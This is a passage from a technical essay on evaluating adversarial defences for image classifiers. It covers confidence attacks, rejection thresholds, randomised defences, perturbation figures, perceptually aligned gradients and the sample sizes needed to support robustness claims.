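The stopping rule may also explain an odd result from Grabinski and colleagues. Confidence scores did not reveal the ordinary networks' mistakes under PGD, but under Square Attack they revealed those mistakes about as well as they did for robust networks. The Square Attack stopped as soon as the label changed, so the wrong class had only a slim lead, while PGD may have kept raising the wrong class's score. Grabinski and colleagues suspect instead that the robust networks had overfitted to attacks like the ones in their training, which were mostly gradient-based, but the stopping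 rule is a simpler possible explanation. Running Square Attack for a fixed number of steps to raise the wrong class's score would help decide between the two.

### Changing the score but not the label

*Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies attacks that change a classifier's confidence but must leave its predicted label the same. The success rates in the previous sections would all be zero for such an attack, but it could still do damage wherever a system uses confidence to decide which predictions to trust.

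Galil and El-Yaniv showed this for image classifiers in 2021 by lowering confidence in correct predictions and raising it in wrong ones. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, did the same to four models that answer questions about images. They allowed changes of at most 8/255 and required the written answer to stay exactly the same.

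The evaluation measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Across three sets of questions and seven ways of reading confidence from the models, the typical value was between 0.72 and 0.83 without an attack. Under attack it was at most 0.09, so wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than correct ones. Of the 84 combinations tested under attack, 83 fell below 0.5.

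Those figures assume that the attacker knows which answers are correct, so they are best read as the most damage such an attack can do. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know this and simply lowers high scores and raises low ones. This gave values between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two ways of reading confidence that they could test fairly, so even the weaker attack makes the confidence misleading.

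They then tested a filter that accepts only confident answers, set to let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under the stronger attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After adjusting for how often the models are normally wrong, they found that a system could be less accurate with the filter than without it.

More elaborate uncertainty estimates are also vulnerable to attack. Bayesian models average their predictions over many plausible settings of their parameters, which some researchers have suggested makes them naturally resistant. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) directly attacked the uncertainty of such models, including a classifier of handwritten digits, and found that small perturbations could change it markedly. The attacker only needs to be able to draw samples from the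 model's predictions, and doesn't need a formula for them.

### Rejecting images with low confidence

Many defences reject an image if its top score is below a threshold. A targeted attack then has to make the target the top label and raise its score to the threshold. If the threshold is above 50%, reaching it is enough, because no other class can have a higher score.

An attack that only lowers the true class's score is badly suited to getting a cat picture classified as "ship" with high confidence. It might leave the picture with 45% for dog, 45% for ship and 10% for cat, which a threshold of 60% would reject. An attack that raises "ship" directly might reach 70% within the same budget and pass. A test using only the first attack would therefore overstate how well the threshold protects the classifier. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026)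 notes that detectors often fail against attackers who know about them.

CCAT, the defence that tiny perturbations could make reject almost every image, was an early attempt to build a network around a threshold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained the network to become less confident as an attacked image moves away from the original. The desired probabilities are

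λ × (100% for the true class) + (1 − λ) × (equal shares for all classes)

with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞ / ε)^10

With ten classes, confidence in the true class should be 100% on the original image, 41% at a tenth of the budget and 10% at half of it. Confidence falls quickly by design, which helps explain why such small changes could trigger rejections.

Stutz and colleagues tested the defence with attacks that raise the score of whichever wrong class is highest. Their main attack runs for 1,000 steps, discards any step that doesn't improve the score, and returns the best image it found. They set the threshold using only clean images, so that the system would reject at most 1% of those it labelled correctly.

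The table compares CCAT with adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Both networks could reject images. The error rate is the share of images with an accepted wrong label, among those for which the attacker could get any label accepted.

| Test | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 0.03 in l-infinity | 56.0% | 39.1% |
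| CIFAR-10, 0.03 in l-infinity | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 in l2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT did better on SVHN but slightly worse on CIFAR-10 under the kind of attack both networks had trained on. Adversarial training that uses only attacked images had an error rate of 48.3% on SVHN, so CCAT's lead over it is smaller. CCAT's clearest gain is against l2 attacks, which neither network had seen in training.

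The SVHN results also depend heavily on how many attacks the evaluator combines. Stutz and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack, with 84 starts in total, and kept the most confident mistake for each image. CCAT's error rate was 23.6% under the strongest single run and 39.1% under all the runs combined. For adversarial training, the rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. An evaluator who used only the strongest run for each model would have measured CCAT's advantage as 28.5 percentage points instead of 16.9.

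### The curve to report

A confidence threshold such as 60% can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the logits. On the four-pixel classifier, it would reject both the clean image and the attacked one, but if the logits were multiplied by 20, it would accept both. Evaluators should therefore describe a threshold by the share of correctly labelled clean images it rejects.

They should also show results at other thresholds. One set of attacks is enough if each attack raises the target class's score as far as it can. The evaluator records the highest target score reached on each image, then counts how many pass each threshold. An invented example starts with 900 images that a classifier labels correctly before any attack or rejection.

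| Threshold | Clean images rejected | Target accepted after attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 200 of 900 (22.2%) |
| 70% | 4% | 120 of 900 (13.3%) |
| 90% | 15% | 30 of 900 (3.3%) |

A developer could report the 3.3% and leave out the 15% of good images lost to achieve it. Birur and colleagues use a stricter denominator that counts only inputs the model accepted at the same threshold before the attack. They found that thresholds did not reliably stop attacks on text models.

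The first two columns show the negative effect on clean images. Carlini and colleagues recommend showing this with a ROC curve. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, but Stutz and colleagues avoid this because much of the area comes from thresholds that reject too many clean images to be practical.

A related curve plots risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of images the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images it labels wrongly. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) plots these curves for several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The table shows three strong methods under AutoAttack at 8/255.

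| Training method | Robust accuracy | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 52.4% | 26% |
| IKL-AT | 55.4% | 23% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 49.9% | 18% |

Even the best of these systems would have to reject about three quarters of the attacked images to keep mistakes to 5% of the images it accepts. IKL-AT could have accepted 58% of the attacked images if its confidence had been higher for every correct answer than for every wrong one. It loses most of that potential coverage because it gives some wrong answers high confidence.

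IKL-AT has the higher robust accuracy but the lower coverage, so you can't tell from robust accuracy alone which system is safer when it can reject images. But the difference between the top two methods is small, and TRADES-AWP's robust accuracy varied by about three points between training runs. The finding that all three methods have low coverage is more certain.

Sournac and colleagues also propose a new training method that does better on their measures of accuracy and ranking. The method trains a model against attacks on its uncertainty estimate, but the reported tests use AutoAttack and PGD, which are designed to cause wrong labels, not high confidence in them. An attack aimed at confidence would probably lower the coverage of all these systems and might change their order.

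### Scores that change from run to run

A randomised defence has no single confidence score for an image. The four-pixel defence that resets one random pixel to 0.5 has four possible runs. The best attacked image at a budget of 0.06 gives these scores for the target class:

| Pixel reset | Original logits | Logits × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 50.5% | 59.9% |
| b | 52.0% | 83.2% |
| c | 53.5% | 94.3% |
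| d | 49.0% | 31.0% |

With the larger logits, one run of the defence could give the target class 94.3% confidence, while another run on the same image could give the true class 69.0%. Someone who ran the defence only once could accurately report either result.

Averaging target scores across runs can hide successful attacks. The average target score is 67.1%, below a threshold of 70%, but the target passes that threshold on two of the four runs. Evaluators should apply the system's actual rule to each run and then count the results. If the system itself averages several runs before it answers, that average counts as one run.

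Arce and colleagues repeat each experiment several times and report the mean plus or minus two standard errors. This shows how precisely they know the mean, but it can hide the spread across runs. Suppose a defended classifier gives the target label 95% confidence on 30 runs and 5% on the other 70. The attacker gets a very confident target label on 30% of the runs, but a reader who sees only the mean of 32% and its margin of about eight points could conclude that the defence reliably keeps confidence in the target well below 50%.

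For each attacked image, a useful report gives the number of runs, the shares that ended in the true class, the target class and any other class, and the lowest, median and highest target scores. The runs should use fresh random draws because the score from the attacker's search is usually too high. An attacker who tries many perturbations and keeps the one with the best score is partly selecting lucky draws.

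The number of runs limits what a failed attack can show. If the target class never appears in 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 7%.

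## Reading image panels and visualised perturbations

Defence papers usually illustrate their results with a row of three pictures showing a clean image, the perturbation and the attacked image. The first and last have labels and confidence scores below them, often from both the undefended and the defended classifier. A figure like this gives a good idea of what an attack looks like, but its value as evidence about a defence depends mostly on details that aren't visible in the pictures, so the caption has to include them.

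### The panda and the gibbon

These figures follow the example of a panda picture that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014 to demonstrate the fast gradient sign method. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, labels the clean photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labels the attacked photograph, which looks the same, "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the reproduction in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. Morimoto and colleagues still used the figure as their example of an adversarial image in 2026.

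The attack was untargeted, although it is easy to assume otherwise. OpenAI, for instance, describes the perturbation as one calculated to make the network recognise a gibbon. The formula is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the network's error on the image x, and y is the true class, "panda". The formula moves the image away from "panda", and "gibbon" doesn't appear in it. The figure is therefore good evidence that a tiny change can cause a very confident mistake, but it doesn't show that the attacker could have chosen the mistake.

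Even the size of the perturbation is hard to read from the figure. The caption gives ε as .007 and equates this with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) says the same perturbation is too small to save in a standard 8-bit PNG file. Both descriptions roughly fit if the network's inputs run from −1 to 1, because .007 is then about 0.9 of an 8-bit step (1/255 of the input range). On the more common scale from 0 to 1, it would be 1.8 steps. A caption should therefore give the budget in 8-bit steps or state the scale.

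The middle panel shows bright coloured static only because Goodfellow and colleagues amplified it for display, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. Without amplification it would look like a flat, even colour. The method moves the red, green and blue values of each pixel up or down by the same amount, so the static has only eight possible colours wherever the gradient isn't zero.

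### What each panel can establish

An older figure has a better caption for its perturbations. It is the one with the photographs that AlexNet labels "ostrich", and lecture slides from Bar-Ilan University (2021) reproduce its caption, which explains that the middle panel shows the difference between the two images magnified ten times, shifted by 128 and clamped. In other words,

displayed value = 128 + 10 × change, cut off at 0 and 255

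An unchanged value appears as mid-grey, a rise of 8 appears as 208, and a fall of 8 appears as 48. All rises of 13 or more look the same because they appear as 255, the maximum. Some authors instead stretch each perturbation to fill the whole range, so one with a maximum change of 1/255 looks as large as one with a maximum change of 32/255.

The perturbation panel can show that an attack is broken. If the panel is plain grey, the attack never changed the image, as happened with PGD on the four-pixel classifier that rounds its inputs. The attacked image can also show signs that an attack exceeded its budget. Fort printed an example from the faulty first re-test of his defence, with changes of up to 83/255, and the damage is obvious.

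| Panel | What a reader can check | What the caption must add |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Whether the true class is clear to a person | The dataset and how the authors chose the image |
| Perturbation | Whether the attack changed anything, and where | Magnification and the colour that means "no change" |
| Attacked image | Whether the change is visible | Budget, distance measure, attack, number of steps and target class |
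| Labels and scores | Which class won | Which classifier the attack was built against, and the number of runs |

Authors most often leave out which classifier the attack was built against. Suppose the undefended classifier labels an attacked cat picture "dog", while the defended classifier labels the same picture "cat". If the authors built the attack against the undefended classifier, the figure shows only that one attack failed to transfer. Comparing the two classifiers requires two attacked images, one built against each classifier, and a perturbation panel for each image.

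A complete caption for an invented CIFAR-10 figure might read:

> Test image 4,127 was drawn at random. Its true class is cat, and the target class is dog. The attack used targeted PGD through the whole defended classifier, with 400 steps, 20 random draws per step and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The perturbation is magnified 15 times, and mid-grey means no change. Over 50 fresh runs, the defended classifier returned "cat" 41 times, "dog" 6 times and "deer" 3 times.

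CIFAR-10 has no fox-like classes, so that count can be omitted. The other three counts cover all 50 runs and show that the attacker got the chosen label on 12% of them, which a single label would not show. With a budget of 8/255, the perturbation can be magnified about 15 times before it reaches the limit of the display range.

A figure can also show every class's score. *Panda or not Panda?* (2023) presents an interactive version of the usual figure, with paired bars for each class's confidence before and after the attack. The bars make it easy to spot a third class with a high score, although they have the same problems of scale as any other confidence scores.

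### Feature maps, heat maps and loss surfaces

A feature map shows how strongly part of a network responds to each area of an image. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an expert used such maps to work out why a network misclassified an attacked image of a panda as a monkey. The responses to the clean and attacked images began to differ at a particular layer. Later maps showed that the network no longer detected a black-white boundary in the attacked image, which the expert concluded was the root cause of the error.

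Maps like these can show where two images start to produce different responses. To show that the difference caused the mistake, a researcher would have to restore the missing response and see whether the label "panda" came back. The caption should name the layer and explain how the displayed neurons were chosen, and the maps for both images should use the same colour scale.

A heat map of the areas that contributed most to a label can make a wrong label look reasonable. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes attacked images whose wrong labels most people rejected when shown the whole picture but accepted when shown the explanation. Sometimes the explanation drew attention to a real object, such as a tripod. In other cases, such as "torch" and "honeycomb", it made the context ambiguous, so the wrong label seemed plausible. Authors should therefore print the whole image beside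 the heat map, and say which class the map explains and which method produced it.

Loss-surface plots are more useful for judging an attack, because spikes in the surface are a reason to distrust the result when an attack fails. But the choice of axes can hide the spikes. Almost any surface can look flat if the horizontal axes cover only a hundredth of the perturbation budget, and a vertical axis with too large a range also makes spikes look smaller. The caption should give the two directions, their length compared with the budget, the vertical scale and the number of random draws in each average.

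### Perturbations that look like the target

The most persuasive display is an attacked image that has begun to look like the target class. If an attacker can get the label "cat" only by making the image resemble a cat, the classifier seems to rely on the same features people do.

This idea comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, in which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used PGD to find high-loss images for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The images for ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those for adversarially trained networks often looked like real examples of another class.

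Tsipras and colleagues explained this as a result of adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, so the changes that still affect its output should be ones that people notice. They also took the images as evidence against gradient masking, since following the gradient had led to a meaningful picture. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in networks that use randomised smoothing, which suggested that robust classifiers in general might have it.

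The pictures were made with much larger perturbation budgets than those used in training. The table gives both sets of budgets on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images and distance | Training budget | Display budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| MNIST, l2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 4/255 | about 32/255 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Reduced ImageNet, l-infinity | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
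| Reduced ImageNet, l2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Tsipras and colleagues say that they enlarged the budgets to make the changes visible, and that changes this large can change an image's true class. The pictures are good evidence of which features the networks respond to, but much weaker evidence of what an attacker can do within the training budget.

Their finding is also limited to one direction, that robust networks tend to produce perturbations that look like another class. A developer who offers such perturbations as proof of robustness needs the converse, that networks which produce them tend to be robust. Suppose that 10 of 100 new defences are robust, and that 9 of those 10 produce target-like perturbations. If 20 of the 90 weak defences do so too, then 29 defences produce target-like perturbations, and only 9 of them (31%) are robust.

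*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that adversarial training with a very small perturbation budget gives a network interpretable features without high robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients look most natural at an intermediate level of robustness and less natural above it. The less robust of two networks may therefore produce the more natural-looking perturbation.

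Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse directly. They trained networks on clean images only, with the loss

cross-entropy + λ · Σₜ [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ fₜ(x), g(x, t) ) ]

Here fₜ is the network's score for class t, and g(x, t) is a direction that should make x look more like that class. In one version, g pointed from x to the most similar training image of class t, and in another it came from a diffusion model. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack.

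| Network and training | Clean | l2, 0.5 | l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (l-infinity) | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| ViT, nearest image | 79.00% | 13.91% | 0.15% |
| ViT, diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |

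Ganz and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients bring robustness, but Zhang and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that interpretable gradients don't guarantee it. The results partly support both claims. Training for alignment clearly helped, especially under l2. But at 8/255 the aligned networks kept between 0.15% and 23.97% accuracy, even though Ganz and colleagues judged by eye that all of them had more meaningful gradients than ordinary networks. A reader can't tell from the pictures alone whether a defence is near the top or the bottom of that range.

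### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) worked from the converse hypothesis that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people, and they built a defence to support it.

The defence first shrinks copies of a 32-by-32 CIFAR image to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels, enlarges them back to full size and stacks them with the original, so the network receives 12 numbers per pixel instead of three. It also shifts each version slightly at random and adds noise and small changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this idea from the tiny involuntary movements of the human eye.

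The defence then predicts a class from many layers of the network, using a small linear classifier for each. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final output raises the target class's probability only in the last few layers, while earlier layers still respond mostly to the true class. Attacks on early layers also had little effect on later ones. These experiments attacked one layer at a time, but an attacker who knows about the defence can attack all of them together.

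A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions:

1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's largest logit.
2. From each class's results, subtract the largest result that any layer gave that class.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest result across the layers.

The released code uses the third-highest result. The purpose of this rule is easier to see in an invented example with three layers, where the rule uses the middle result and an attack has fooled only layer 3.

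| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Plain average | 3 | 5.7 | 1 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The plain average gives "dog" because one extreme score outweighs the other two layers, while CrossMax gives "cat". But CrossMax hides useful information from an attacker. If layer 3's dog logit rises from 12 to 13, no CrossMax score changes, so the gradient for that logit is zero. With a plain average, the dog score would rise by a third of a point.

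Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three of these systems and reported 71.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. The best RobustBench models they compared against reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Their CIFAR-10 result came from only 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight points. Light adversarial training raised their results to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100.

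Zhang and colleagues describe how an attack that starts from a blank image and aims for "cat" produces something with cat-like features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from plain grey and published four such images for each of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, to show that they hadn't picked the best ones. The same procedure produced noise on an ordinary network, and only suggestive patterns on a leading adversarially trained one. When the attack started from photographs, it divided a pear into two apples, and turned a cloud into a snowy mountain and an elephant into a spiky green dinosaur.

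Each pixel in those photographs could change by up to 128/255, which is 16 times the usual budget of 8/255 and enough to erase any image. The pictures therefore can't show what happens at the usual budget.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments also show that target-like pictures don't require a robust classifier. They attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together, and wrote the perturbation as a sum of parts with different resolutions:

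P = Σᵣ rescale(Pᵣ), with r from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224

The attack included random noise and small shifts. After 50 steps, the images looked like their target classes. GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced, two chat models of the time, correctly identified all eight images they were shown.

A similar experiment on CLIP added the components of the attack one at a time. A full-resolution perturbation aimed at a description of the University of Cambridge looked like noise. Adding random noise during the attack gave a hint of structure, adding shifts gave recognisable buildings, and adding all the resolutions gave a complete picture. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) develops this into a method for generating images from CLIP models.

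How a perturbation looks depends partly on how the attacker builds it. A caption should state whether the attack used several resolutions, noise or shifts, and a comparison between classifiers should use the same attack on each. The grey-image comparison used the same attack on all three networks, so the defended network did behave differently from the other two. Its stacked input may explain much of the difference, because gradients passing through the shrunken copies affect whole blocks of pixels.

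### From 61.8% to 10.9%

For the corrected version of their re-test, Zhang and colleagues trained the models with the official code because Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released their larger models. Clean accuracy was 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and 64.1% on CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 on 100 images from each dataset as Zhang and colleagues improved the attack, with the change at each step in brackets.

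| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% (−7.8) | 34.6% (−13.3) |
| Plain average in place of CrossMax during the attack | 32.6% (−21.4) | 22.2% (−12.4) |
| Averaging the gradient over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% (−5.1) | 19.5% (−2.7) |
| More draws, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% (−16.2) | 13.8% (−5.7) |
| Best result for each image, with a second attack | 10.9% (−0.4) | 13.6% (−0.2) |

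Replacing CrossMax made the largest difference on CIFAR-10, but the long PGD attack contributed slightly more on CIFAR-100. EOT looks unimportant in the table partly because of the order of the rows, since the number of random draws rises to as many as 100 in the next row. In a smaller test on 32 images, Zhang and colleagues found that using enough draws was crucial, but using more than 100 brought no consistent gain.

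The second attack was a version of APGD, the self-adjusting search in AutoAttack. It started with three times the permitted budget, dropped to twice the budget, and spent the last 40% of its steps within the permitted budget. On its own, it reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. The two attacks were built differently but gave similar results, which makes a mistake like the one in the first re-test less likely.

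With 100 images, the 10.9% figure has a margin of error of about six points, but even 17% would be far below the original estimate. The original attack's 60% pass rate on the binarization test was already a warning sign. Fort had measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model, using attacks that stayed within the budget. He rightly calls this non-trivial robustness, but if the true figure is close to 20%, it is less than half of the 48.16% in the original paper.

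The pictures were not good evidence against gradient masking, although they showed that an attack could easily produce a recognisable target from a blank image. With an unlimited perturbation budget, an attack can follow the broad slope of the loss surface for a long way, but within 8/255 the small spikes on that slope matter much more. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also combined interpretable perturbations with low robustness under adaptive attack.

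Zhang and colleagues also showed some of the perturbations that broke the defence within the normal budget. A few were clearly interpretable, including one that turned a cat into a dog, but others weren't. An attack can therefore succeed without resembling the target class, even on a classifier where large-budget attacks do resemble it.

They still call the method an interesting way to produce informative visualisations and edit images, and they see uses for the multi-resolution idea in generating images with a single CLIP model and in studying what networks have learned. It also helps attackers, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed by using it to make images that fooled commercial models such as GPT-4 without inside access to them.

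### When people can't recognise the true class

When a perturbation resembles the target, people may see the target too, which makes it unclear whether the classifier made a mistake. Fort showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled a strong version of his defence with perturbations within 8/255. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose "road" for an attacked house and "mountain" for an attacked sea, as the classifier had. Two images and a short list of options can't show how common this is, but larger studies have found the same effect.

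Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The people then classified the clean versions, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images.

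Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four people gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The other invalid images showed no clear object. If people could correctly label every attacked image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

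The way evaluators count the 727 images changes the network's score by several points:

| Treatment of invalid images | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count as broken | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Leave out | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Count as correct | 8,098 / 10,000 | 80.98% |

Bartoldson and colleagues recommend leaving out invalid attacked images. The problem they describe is real, but the resulting 79.49% is probably too generous. An invalid attacked image doesn't show that the original is safe, because another perturbation within the budget might fool the network while leaving the true class clear. Some images may also have been unclear before the attack, since people made mistakes on the clean versions too. The three people who judged the images all belonged to the research team, so they knew what the study was about.

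*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* also shows why clean images are needed for comparison. An attack using at most ten steps of 0.001 cut a network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%, and people who saw the whole attacked images agreed with 22.01% of the network's new labels. The changes were probably too small to alter what most people saw, and many ImageNet photographs contain several objects or fit several similar classes, so people might have accepted some of those labels for the clean photographs too.

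*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* includes a better control, a flipped version of the perturbation. People saw each image only briefly, and most were less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Most were also less accurate on attacked images than on images with the flipped perturbation, so added noise alone doesn't explain the effect. People who can study an image for as long as they like may do better, so these results don't give an error rate for ordinary viewing.

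*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) suggests that human checks may always be necessary to identify truly adversarial images. For these checks, evaluators should recruit people who don't know the labels or the purpose of the test, show them a mix of clean and attacked images, and offer every class plus an "unclear" option. The attacked images should include some that the classifier got right, since the attack may have made their true class doubtful too.

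The main robust accuracy should still count every changed label as a failure, because this matches the usual claim and what other papers report. Evaluators can also report the number of doubtful images and a second score that excludes them. Before excluding an image, they should attack it again to look for a perturbation that changes the classifier's label while people still recognise the true class. If they find one, the image counts as a failure in both scores. In a targeted attack, an image that people also assign to the target class is still a targeted success, but evaluators should list it separately because the attacker has changed what people see as well as the classifier's label.

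## What one image can prove about a defence

Suppose a paper prints an attacked picture of a cat with a caption saying that the defence works. The attack's target class was "dog", but the defended classifier still labels the picture "cat". This shows only that one attack, aimed at one target, failed on one image in one run at one budget. To conclude that the defence works, a reader has to assume that the result would have been the same with another attack, target, run, image or budget.

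Each of these assumptions can fail on its own. The target row below uses the invented cat picture that needs an l2 change of 0.20 to become "dog" and 0.80 to become "airplane". The other rows use versions of the four-pixel classifier.

| What changes | Classifier keeps the true class | Attacker gets the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Rounding to 0.05, budget 0.03, PGD from the original image | Same defence and budget, every pixel moved 0.03 in its best direction |
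| Target | Budget 0.5, target "airplane" | Same picture and budget, target "dog" |
| Random run | One random pixel reset, budget 0.06, the defence resets d | Same attacked image, the defence resets a, b or c |
| Image | No defence, budget 0.03, all pixels start at 0.5 | Same budget, pixel a starts at 0.55 |
| Budget | No defence, budget 0.04 | No defence, budget 0.041 |

The undefended classifier also withstands every attack on the original image at a budget of 0.03, so a figure made at that budget could make a defence look effective when the classifier would have withstood the attack without it.

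Zimmermann and colleagues compare a proposed defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. On this view, readers should assume that a defence isn't robust until the evaluation convinces them otherwise. An attack failing on one image doesn't prove that the defence is robust, just as checking a theorem about all whole numbers on the number 7 doesn't prove the theorem.

### How many images it takes

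With more computation, an evaluator can try other targets, runs, budgets and attacks on the same image, although there will always be attacks left untried. Learning how the defence performs on other images requires testing a sample of them.

Let p be the share of all such images on which the attack would succeed. If an evaluator draws n images at random, the chance that the attack fails on every one of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of the defence:

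p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random images, no failures | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A defence's success on one randomly chosen image rules out very little. Even five successes in a row are compatible with a defence that fails on almost half of all images. A single failure also raises the upper bound on the failure rate considerably. With one failure in ten images, the rate could be as high as 39%.

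Doctors face the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive this bound and warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. They also use the formula in reverse to plan the size of a study. An evaluator who wants to rule out a failure rate above 10% needs 29 random images without a failure. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 images, and above 1% takes 299.

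*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives a shortcut for samples of more than 30, dividing 3 by the number of patients. It also tells reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The equivalent check for a defence is how strong the attack was, which the formula doesn't measure. Against a rounding defence, PGD started from the original image would fail on all 100 images in a random sample. The evaluator could correctly report that the defence fails against that attack on at most 3% of images, even if a better attack would succeed on most of the same images.

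More random testing doesn't solve this either. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who deliberately searches for one may find it quickly.

### Choosing the picture

The formula also assumes that nobody chose the images after seeing the results. If a defence fails on 90% of 1,000 test images, it succeeds on 100. Five images drawn at random would all be successes about once in 100,000 tries. Developers who pick from the successes can print a row of five every time, and they have enough to fill 20 rows without repeating an image.

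A successful example chosen by a defence's developers is almost no evidence that the defence is strong. If one defence withstands an attack on 90% of images and another on 10%, a success on a randomly chosen image is nine times as likely with the first, so it is some evidence of a strong defence. But the developers of either defence could find a success to show, so the reader learns only that the failure rate is below 100%.

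Researchers can select a favourable example without intending to mislead. They want a clear photograph and a tidy result, and may try several targets or runs before choosing a figure. If a randomised defence returns the true class on only 30% of runs, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten runs will be correct.

Critics can also make a good defence look hopeless by choosing which images to show. If it fails on 1% of 1,000 images, they can print only those ten failures. Tramèr and colleagues faced this selection problem when they chose thirteen defences to attack. They selected papers that had passed review at one of three leading conferences and that each illustrated a different idea. They also state that the results didn't affect which evaluations they presented. Their thirteen successes are therefore much better evidence about published defences than thirteen picked from a longer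 list would be, though the sample wasn't random.

### What a single image is good for

One valid counterexample refutes a claim that no perturbation within the budget changes any test image's label. A single image on which the defence succeeds doesn't prove that claim, and refuting a claim about a failure rate takes many more counterexamples.

Zimmermann and colleagues think that researchers rely too heavily on counterexamples, since a critic currently has to produce adversarial images before anyone accepts that a defence is broken. They argue that showing a serious flaw in the evaluation should be enough reason to stop trusting the defence, just as an error on one line is enough to reject a proof. This seems right because, even if the defence is robust, nobody has a good reason to believe it.

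Bugs, such as a perturbation that exceeds the budget, are also easiest to find on a single image. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the attack's loss at every step for one image. The loss should improve on most steps. If it jumps around, a smaller step size may help.

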